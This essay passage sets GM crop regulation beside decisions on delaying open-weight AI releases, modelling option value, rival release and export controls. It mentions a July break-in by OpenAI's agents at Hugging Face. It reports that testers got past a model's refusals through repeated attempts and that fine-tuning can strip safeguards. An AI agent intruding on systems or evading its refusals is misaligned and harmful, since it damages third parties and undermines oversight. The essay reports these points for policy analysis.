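The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety is the main treaty on moving living GM organisms between countries. Governments adopted it in January 2000, and it took effect in September 2003. Before the first shipment of a GM seed for planting, the exporter must notify the importing country. That country has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and normally 270 days to decide whether to allow the import. It must base the decision on a risk assessment. It may refuse because the evidence is uncertain, and its silence does not count as consent.

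Grain for food, feed or processing follows a looser procedure. A country that approves a GM crop for its own market reports the decision to an online registry, and other members can decide under their own laws whether to import it. One registry entry, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1417* (Biosafety Clearing-House, 2026), records that the EU has renewed its approval of a herbicide-tolerant maize. Such grain is usually alive, so the treaty is weakest on one of the most likely routes of escape.

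The United States, Canada, Argentina and Australia have not joined the treaty, but their absence matters less because members can still apply their own rules to imports from those countries. The treaty clearly could not stop people who never notified anyone, and its overall effect is hard to measure because many members would probably have regulated GM crops anyway.

### Bans that farmers overtook

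Brazil's biosafety commission cleared Monsanto's glyphosate-tolerant soybean in 1998, but a consumer group and Greenpeace won a court order that blocked commercial planting. Farmers in Argentina were already growing the crop legally, and people smuggled seed over the border into Rio Grande do Sul, Brazil's southernmost state.

Soybeans mostly fertilise themselves, so saved seed keeps its traits. A farmer who sows 60 kilograms on a hectare and harvests 2,400 has 40 times as much seed. One 25-tonne lorryload would plant about 420 hectares. If farmers replanted the whole harvest each time, they could plant about 17,000 hectares in the second season and 670,000 in the third. Stopping most of the lorries at the border would therefore delay the spread by only a season or so.

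By 2003 GM plants covered most of the soybean land in Rio Grande do Sul. In March the federal government allowed the sale of the harvest, which would otherwise have been lost. It then issued temporary permissions for planting, and Congress legalised the crop in 2005. AgriBusiness Global reports that Brazil grew 70 million hectares of GM crops in 2025, second only to the United States.

Illegal cotton in India came from inside the country. In 2001 bollworms, caterpillars that eat cotton, ruined many fields in the state of Gujarat but left others healthy. Officials found that a local company, Navbharat Seeds, had sold the owners of the healthy fields a hybrid containing Monsanto's insect-resistance gene. The national government ordered the crop destroyed, but farmers resisted and most of it survived.

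India approved insect-resistant cotton from Monsanto's Indian partnership in March 2002. *Benefits, concerns, and sustainable alternatives to genetically modified crops* (Kole, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reports that it was the country's first legal GM crop and that field trials had begun in the 1990s. The illegal crop may therefore have hastened an approval that was already likely. Many farmers kept buying unapproved seed afterwards because it was cheaper.

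Later, farmers began illegally planting cotton that also tolerated glyphosate, which saved them the cost of weeding by hand. Monsanto's partner had withdrawn its application for this type of cotton in 2016. A government panel estimated that it covered about 15 percent of the cotton land in four states in 2017, and some farmers planted it openly in 2019 as a protest. India had still not approved it in 2025.

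A ban on GM food crops held up better. India put an insect-resistant aubergine on hold in 2010, and Bangladesh approved it three years later. In 2019 Indian officials found GM aubergines growing in the northern state of Haryana and destroyed the plants. Nobody has documented illegal planting on a scale close to that of cotton.

In Thailand, the government research station that sold GM papaya seed by mistake had 85 known customers in the northeast by 2004. The farmers had not known the seed was GM, although trees that resist the ringspot virus would have been useful to them. Thailand did not legalise the crop, and exporters suffered when foreign inspectors found it. The 37 papaya samples that tested positive in Germany suggest that the trade in GM papaya continued, but they could have come from more than one country.

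China's illegal Bt63 rice came from a line that scientists had tested in Hubei province. Seed dealers made money from it, and growers could spend less on insecticide. In 2009 China gave the rice a safety certificate but not the further approval that farmers needed to grow it commercially.

The EU required each shipment of Chinese rice products to arrive with a certificate showing that it contained no GM rice. Inspectors kept finding the GM rice Bt63 for years, but German laboratories found unauthorised GM rice in only 2 of 2,746 samples from 2017 to 2021. The laboratories could not fully identify the GM rice in either sample, but one was probably another Chinese line. This is some evidence that little unauthorised Chinese GM rice was still reaching German shops.

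| Crop | Who gained from its spread | Did legalisation follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Soybeans in Brazil | Growers and smugglers, and later Monsanto through royalties | Yes, temporarily in 2003 and permanently in 2005 |
| Insect-resistant cotton in India | Growers and Navbharat Seeds | Yes, in 2002, but for another company's seed |
| Herbicide-tolerant cotton in India | Growers and illegal seed dealers | Not by 2025 |
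| Papaya in Thailand | Growers whose trees resisted the virus | No |
| Bt63 rice in China | Growers and seed dealers | Only a safety certificate, in 2009 |

Whether a ban works seems to depend more on how much farmers want the seed than on how strict the law is. Growers in Rio Grande do Sul could save seed, sell the harvest and spend less on weeding. A French farmer who wanted MON810 after 2008 would have had to find new hybrid seed each year to control one pest, then sell the maize to buyers who might test it. But we hear more about bans that fail than about bans that work, so the five cases in the table don't tell us how often farmers defy a ban.

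### Mexico's maize

Mexico halted the planting of GM maize in 1998 but later allowed some field trials. In 2013 a court suspended all new permits while it considered a lawsuit from farmers, scientists and campaigners, and the Supreme Court upheld the suspension in 2021.

In February 2023 Mexico's president, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, banned GM maize in tortillas and dough and ordered a gradual end to its use in animal feed. The United States challenged the decree under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement. In December 2024 a panel ruled that Mexico had not based the measures on an adequate risk assessment, and Mexico withdrew them in February 2025.

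Mexico strengthened its ban on planting GM maize in March 2025 by writing it into the constitution. The amendment requires an assessment of any other use of GM maize, but it does not stop imports. Mexico still imports more than 20 million tonnes of maize a year from the United States, most of it GM.

Mexico's ban has kept GM maize from becoming a commercial crop there, but it did not keep transgenes out of the landraces. Imported grain is a likely source. Nobody has surveyed the landraces regularly enough to tell whether transgenes have become more or less common since the early 2000s.

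### Did the rules prevent harm?

| Regime | Area planted | Unauthorised material in food and seed | Feral or wild plants with transgenes | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Very large reduction | Low in German food, but still present | Probably far fewer than in North America | Not demonstrated |
| Switzerland | No commercial planting | Some probably arrived in imported wheat | Small populations near ports and railways | Not demonstrated |
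| Mexico (maize) | No commercial planting | Present in some saved seed | Present in some landraces | Unknown |
| Brazil, until 2005 | Failed in the south | Very common in the south | Little risk, as soybeans have no close wild relatives there | Not demonstrated |
| India | Failed for cotton, mostly held for food crops | Illegal cotton seed common | Little evidence | Not demonstrated |
| Thailand | Small illegal plantings | Persisted in papaya exports | Unknown | Exporters lost sales |
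| China (rice) | Illegal plantings only | Reached Europe until at least 2013 | Unknown | Exporters faced extra controls |

The last column is nearly empty because showing that a rule prevented harm requires evidence of harm where the rule did not apply. Sohn and colleagues found no reports of serious damage from feral GM rapeseed, even in countries that grow it on a large scale. But researchers have looked much less closely at other plants, and the effect of transgenes on wild cotton in Mexico suggests that a change can go unnoticed for years.

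Strict rules also caused some of the losses that followed escapes. American growers lost sales over LL601 rice because Europe and other markets refused any trace of it, although American regulators considered it safe. Supporters of the rules can fairly reply that customers are entitled to refuse a product nobody has approved. On this view, the rules protected the buyers' choice, and the company that let the rice escape caused the loss.

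A defender of precaution could also compare the rules to insurance. A household whose home never burns down has not wasted its premiums, and a lack of disasters so far doesn't prove that strict rules were unnecessary. But whether the rules were worthwhile depends on what people gave up for them, including the benefits they missed.

### Golden Rice and the cost of delay

Golden Rice carries added genes that make its grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer, who led its development, published the first version in 2000. The World Health Organization has estimated that a lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that half of them die within a year of losing their sight.

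The agricultural economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that the delay to Golden Rice had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of healthy life in India over the previous decade. Ingo Potrykus, who co-invented the rice, blamed the delay on rules that treat every GM crop as dangerous until its developer proves otherwise. The risk of escape looks small, because rice seldom cross-pollinates nearby plants and beta-carotene in the grain gives a weed no obvious advantage.

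Critics reply that the rice was not ready. The first version contained so little beta-carotene that Syngenta developed another, with up to 23 times as much, in 2005. Breeders in the Philippines then found that their leading version yielded less than local rice, so they switched to one with the new genes inserted elsewhere in the genome. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that these problems, rather than activists, caused the delay. Meanwhile, capsules handed out by the government and food fortified by companies helped cut the share of young Filipino children with too little vitamin A from about 40 percent in 2003 to 15 percent in 2008.

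Both sides are partly right. The critics have the better explanation for most of the delay before 2017, when the developers applied for approval in the Philippines, so regulation probably caused fewer than the estimated 1.4 million lost years. But precaution plainly caused the later delay. Regulators took until 2021 to allow farmers to grow the rice, and in April 2024, after farmers' groups and Greenpeace had sued, the Philippine Court of Appeals revoked the permit, citing a lack of scientific certainty about safety.

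India's 2010 decision to block GM aubergines is a simpler example, because Bangladesh went ahead with the same crop. Kole and colleagues report that farmers there used much less pesticide and earned more. Indian farmers have gone without those benefits, although a careful estimate of their loss would have to allow for differences in pests, prices and seed quality between the two countries.

### Europe's new rules for edited plants

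The EU has since relaxed its rules for some plants made with new genomic techniques, such as gene editing, which can change a plant's own DNA without adding a gene from an unrelated species. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) announced the final vote on 17 June. The regulation entered into force on 16 July, but most of it will not apply until 17 July 2028, according to the patent firm J A Kemp (2026).

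The new law puts these plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once the authorities have verified this, the plants count as conventional, and only their seed needs a label. Category 2 covers plants with more complex changes, which still need a risk assessment, an authorisation and a GM label. The European Commission has to adopt the detailed rules before the law applies, and it collected public comments on them until 28 September 2026.

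The new law does not relax the rules for transgenes from unrelated species. It also bars plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or make insecticides from category 1, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. Most recorded escapes involve one of these two traits.

Edited plants will be harder to trace than the crops in that record. An edit may leave no inserted DNA to test for, only a one-letter change that could also have occurred naturally. A laboratory that knows about the edit can look for it, but may be unable to prove that anyone made it deliberately.

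## When is it worth delaying a release that cannot be undone?

A delay is worthwhile when the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds the benefit people lose by waiting. But a developer that holds back an AI model prevents little harm if a rival publishes an equally capable one in the meantime. In mid-2026 the best open-weight models were a few months behind the best closed ones at hacking, so a delay of a few weeks was much easier to justify than one of a year.

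### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered when a society should build on wild land if it doesn't yet know how much the land is worth in its natural state. A society that waits can learn more and still build later, but it can't bring the wilderness back after building. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year, showing that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages choose irreversible projects too often.

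Even a planner who cares only about the average outcome, not about risk, should count the chance to act on later information as a benefit of waiting. Economists call this benefit "option value."

Justus Wesseler, who later put a figure on the delay to Golden Rice, applied the idea to GM crops with several colleagues. Nobody could say what it would cost if, for instance, a herbicide-tolerance gene settled permanently in wild beet. The economists therefore calculated the largest irreversible cost at which immediate planting would still be worthwhile:

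*I* = *W* / *h* + *R*

*W* is the benefit that ends when farmers stop planting the crop, such as extra profit. *R* is any permanent benefit, such as pesticide damage that never happens. The hurdle *h*, which is greater than one, represents the value of waiting. Suppose *W* is €300 million and *R* is €10 million. An ordinary cost-benefit comparison would favour planting if the irreversible cost were below €310 million, but a hurdle of 1.5 lowers that limit to €210 million.

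The hurdle rises with uncertainty about the benefits. With a 5 percent interest rate and no expected growth in benefits, the hurdle is about 1.4 if benefits typically vary by 10 percent a year, and about 1.9 if they vary by 20 percent.

In 2004 Matty Demont, Wesseler and Eric Tollens used this method to judge the European moratorium as it applied to herbicide-tolerant sugar beet. They estimated that the moratorium cost about €169 million a year in lost benefits, but that it was still the right decision if the average household valued the irreversible costs at about €1 a year or more. The result doesn't settle whether the moratorium was right, but a threshold of €1 per household is easier to debate than an unknown ecological harm.

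### A release in two periods

Suppose a release earns 10 in each of two periods, counting the benefits to everyone. There is a 10 percent chance that it turns out to be dangerous and loses 150 in the second period instead.

| Decision | First period | Second period if safe (90%) | Second period if dangerous (10%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no way to withdraw | 10 | 10 | −150 | 4 |
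| Release now, and withdraw on bad news | 10 | 10 | 0 | 19 |
| Wait, learn, then release only if safe | 0 | 10 | 0 | 9 |

Releasing in the first period has an expected value of 10 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 150 = 4. This is positive, so a planner who ignored the possibility of learning would release. Without new information, waiting would be worth nothing, because releasing in the second period has an expected value of 9 − 15 = −6 and the planner wouldn't do it. With new information, waiting is worth 9, which is more than the 4 from releasing in the first period.

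If the developer can withdraw the release, it should release at once, because doing so is worth 19 and waiting is worth only 9. This is the main argument for treating a hosted model differently from published weights, but it assumes that the developer learns of a problem before it causes harm.

### A rival who may not wait

Now suppose that a rival may release an equivalent model during the wait, with probability *r*. If the model is dangerous, the rival's release causes the same loss of 150, whatever the first developer decides. Waiting is then worth

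9 − 0.1 × 150 × *r* = 9 − 15*r*

Assuming the rival releases too late to produce any benefit in the first period, waiting is better than releasing immediately only if *r* is below one third. An immediate release is worth 4, while waiting is worth 6 at *r* = 0.2 and 1.5 at *r* = 0.5.

More generally, let *b* be the benefit per period, *p* the chance that the release is dangerous and *L* the loss. Waiting pays when

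*pL*(1 − *r*) > *b*

The left side is the expected harm that waiting prevents, and the right side is the benefit that people give up. A longer wait makes people give up more benefit and also gives the rival more time.

Two developers can also both decide against waiting because each thinks the other might release. If each thinks the other has an even chance of releasing, both will release, and the expected result is 4, compared with 9 if both had waited. A rule that binds both developers, or a promise that each believes, can therefore achieve more than restraint by one developer alone.

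A company that expects to pay for none of the harm would release immediately, which is the problem that liability proposals try to solve.

### How long before a rival catches up?

The best public evidence on the lag between closed and open models concerns hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months. The institute had measured six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

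The testers gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The testers also had models attack simulated networks without help. One attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in that attack as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

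These results are good evidence that the lag is short, but the exact figures are less certain. Only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level, and the simulated networks had no defenders. The institute did not try hard to maximize the open models' performance, so it may have slightly overestimated the lag. It also warned that open models might take longer to match the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Later tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation fit the British estimate, according to the AI news site The Decoder. Chinese open models kept improving but remained well behind the leading American ones.

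Suppose an open equivalent of a new closed model is equally likely to appear at any time from four to seven months later. Then *r* is zero for a wait of up to four months, reaches one third at five months, and is one at seven. If the other numbers stayed the same, waiting would no longer be worthwhile after five months. This applies to a frontier company deciding whether to publish weights. A developer of open models has closer rivals. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published Kimi K3's weights the month after GLM-5.2 came out, so either company would probably have prevented little by waiting if the other did not.

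### Does the rival's release do the same harm?

A delayed release may do less harm if other people have used the wait to prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release. Anthropic first gave access to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. *Model Panic*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, reports that Mythos found hundreds of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, and decades-old flaws in the OpenBSD operating system and the video software FFmpeg.

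If someone repairs a flaw during the wait, a later open model can't exploit it on an updated machine. If such repairs halve the loss from a rival's release, waiting is worth 9 − 7.5*r* and is the better choice as long as *r* is below two thirds.

The R Street Institute is sceptical of such restrictions. It wants policymakers to consider whether limiting access to one company's model controls the capability itself, or only determines who can use it easily. This is a strong objection to withholding a model indefinitely, but a much weaker one to a pause that gives defenders a few months to repair software.

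A rival's release can also be worse than the original. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers could usually get past the refusal with only a few more attempts.

How much a delay of a few months helps depends on the danger. A software company can often repair a flaw within weeks, although its customers may be slow to update. Anthropic pointed out in a July 2026 statement that biology may be much harder to defend. Someone might quickly make a dangerous virus with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years even in the best case. A seven-month head start would do little to reduce the harm from such a virus, so a delay would be useful mainly if it led to a decision not to publish.

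### What can a developer learn without publishing?

The example assumed that waiting reveals for certain whether the model is dangerous. If tests instead detect only a share *q* of dangerous models, waiting is worthwhile only if 15 × *q* × (1 − *r*) is more than 10. Without a rival, the tests have to catch more than two thirds of dangerous models. If *r* is 0.2, they have to catch more than 83 percent.

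Staged release lets a developer learn more about a model without giving up all the benefit of releasing it. The developer can begin with its own tests, then let outside specialists attack the model, then sell access through its own servers, and finally publish the weights, which is the only stage it cannot reverse.

Suppose hosted access yields 7 in the first period instead of 10, because some users need to modify the model or keep their data at home. If hosting reveals the danger before any harm occurs, and the developer publishes the weights only if the model is safe, the expected total is 7 + 0.9 × 10 = 16. With a rival, the total is 16 − 15*r*, which is better than immediate release unless *r* is above 0.8. Hosting first is therefore worthwhile in many cases where withholding the model entirely would not be.

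OpenAI tried a form of staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published four versions between February and November, from smallest to largest, and watched for misuse. In August, while the largest was still unreleased, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own version of it. OpenAI published the original in November and said it had found no strong evidence of misuse. This is only one case, and GPT-2 was very weak by today's standards.

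Hosted access can reveal what people try to do with a model and how often its safeguards fail. Specialists with the weights can test how much retraining it takes to remove those safeguards. But neither will reveal everything. Tse and colleagues warn that ordinary users can weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they train it on harmless data. They also note that many products may depend on a few open models, so one hidden flaw could cause many of those products to fail at once. The developer can publish a correction but cannot make anyone install it.

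Some dangers of releasing a crop or an AI model appear only at large scale. Small trials of bentgrass, for example, badly underestimated how far its pollen would travel from the large Oregon fields. Developers learn nothing new about such dangers by waiting longer unless they also widen access.

### Tiers and reviews

The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, turned these questions into an urgent political dispute. Within a day of its launch on 16 July 2026, it displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a popular coding leaderboard, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), an article from CNAS, a Washington security think tank. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that US officials accused Moonshot of illegally using output from Anthropic's models. Some officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese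 open models.

Technology companies responded with a public letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which compares open weights to the open-source software that supports most of the internet. Anthropic also opposed a ban, partly because criminals would ignore it. Brazil's failure to keep out smuggled soybeans supports that argument, and model weights are far easier to smuggle than seed.

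Many people in the debate therefore want to restrict particular releases instead of open weights in general. *Beyond the Binary* proposes a tiered system in which developers may publish more capable models only with credible evidence that the risks are manageable. Tse and colleagues would also set stricter limits for open models than for closed ones, because developers can't add safeguards to an open model after release. Under the formula, developers would delay only models with a high *p* or *L*, and could publish small speech or translation models at once.

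Tiers depend on reliable tests for dangerous capabilities. CNAS warns that without them, regulators will sometimes set the threshold in the wrong place and permit a dangerous model, which will then spread around the world. Regulators could correct the threshold for later models, but they could not recall the one already released.

Several sides support reviews before release. Anthropic wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and thinks the tests would have to be global to be effective. An article in Tech Policy Press calls banning open models "a terrible idea" but argues that their developers should still have to reduce the risks to an acceptable level. Just Security discusses requiring models to pass an assessment before they can enter the market. This could keep a model out of American products, but it wouldn't stop criminals from running the model on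 their own computers.

The US government has adopted a voluntary version, in which AI companies give the authorities access to frontier models 30 days before release, according to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy. A wait this short can be worthwhile even if it reveals little. If one period in the example lasts four months, a 30-day delay loses about 2.5 instead of 10. Without a rival, the review is worthwhile if it catches more than one sixth of dangerous models, since 15 × 1/6 = 2.5. But companies can decline to take part, and those most likely to decline may be the ones whose models most need a review.

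### Export controls

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models worldwide. Anthropic could comply only because it hosted the models itself. The government later reversed the decision.

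Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights if they apply at the right points. Anthropic favours controls on powerful chips and a crackdown on large-scale distillation. These measures would lengthen the lag, and so reduce *r*, without stopping anyone from publishing a model they have already built. Anthropic has a commercial interest in slower competitors. Its argument about chips may still be correct, but Chinese companies have found ways around the existing controls and narrowed the gap.

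China proposed its own controls on 16 October. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some used in models and agents. It would restrict the overseas deployment of models that contain these technologies, but not access through websites, apps or other hosted services. It also excludes technology that is already public. Like the example, the draft distinguishes copies that leave the developer's hands from services the developer can still switch off, and it restricts only the copies.

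*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an October article by Vivek Chilukuri for CNAS, describes the draft as a potential shift in China's longtime support for open models. The shift is uncertain because the commerce ministry also promised simpler licensing for open-source exports. The Jamestown Foundation, which studies China, explains that Beijing has used open weights as a hedge against American limits on computing power, so it has a strong reason not to close them off completely. If China did hold back its strongest models, however, *r* would fall for developers everywhere. For example, if an American company delayed a release, a Chinese company would be less likely to publish an equivalent first.

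### Are model weights speech?

Any American licensing rule would probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In the 1990s the State Department used its export rules to refuse the mathematician Daniel Bernstein permission to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. According to an article in Lawfare, a district court held that both his academic paper and his source code were speech, so the restriction was unconstitutional. An appeals court agreed in 1999 but later withdrew its opinion, so the case is a weak precedent.

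Another Lawfare article argues that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech", because people build them from expressive material. If so, courts would examine any restriction very strictly. The obvious objection is that programmers use source code to communicate with each other, but nobody can read an idea in a list of a trillion numbers. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but still wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections.

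Such protections would favour short delays. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the US Supreme Court required that a licensing system hold material back only for a brief, fixed period and allow a prompt court decision. A 30-day review would fit that rule much more easily than an order to wait for proof that a model is safe.

### Who gains from caution?

Opponents of restrictions often argue that caution concentrates power. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open models would favour closed ones in the United States and let other countries lead in open models. Tse and colleagues count a wider distribution of power among the main benefits of open weights, which let more countries and communities study, adapt and govern AI.

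The dominance of a few large companies in GM crops gives this argument some support. In the formula, the benefits of competition are part of *b*, and a higher *b* increases the loss from each month of waiting. But these benefits don't make a particular model any less dangerous.

Some writers would rather promote safer open models than restrict dangerous ones. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States should make developing open models a national priority, since most of the capable ones are now Chinese. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights. A good, safe alternative would attract many ordinary users, but someone who wants to use a model for crime would still choose the one with the weakest safeguards.

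### Waiting can be irreversible too

Delaying a release often does damage that ending the delay can't undo, which the two-period example ignores. A child who goes blind while regulators consider Golden Rice does not recover when they approve it. A security team that lacks a good model during an attack can't stop it with a model released the next month. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July.

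Climate economists met the same difficulty. Charles Kolstad pointed out in 1996 that money spent on pollution controls can be as impossible to recover as the pollution itself, so the chance to learn doesn't always favour caution. If waiting causes a permanent loss of *c*, in addition to the benefit already forgone, it is worth 9 − *c* − 15*r*. Without a rival, waiting is worthwhile only if *c* is below 5. With *r* at 0.2, that limit falls to 2.

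Withholding a model leaves more choices open than publishing it, but publishing it later may not undo the harm caused by the delay. After the June shutdown, the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and the American defence contractor Palantir urged its customers to use open weights. The restriction was meant to keep AI under control, but it gave customers a reason to prefer models that nobody can switch off. A third Lawfare article argues that the loss of trust will be hard to repair, even though the government reversed its decision.
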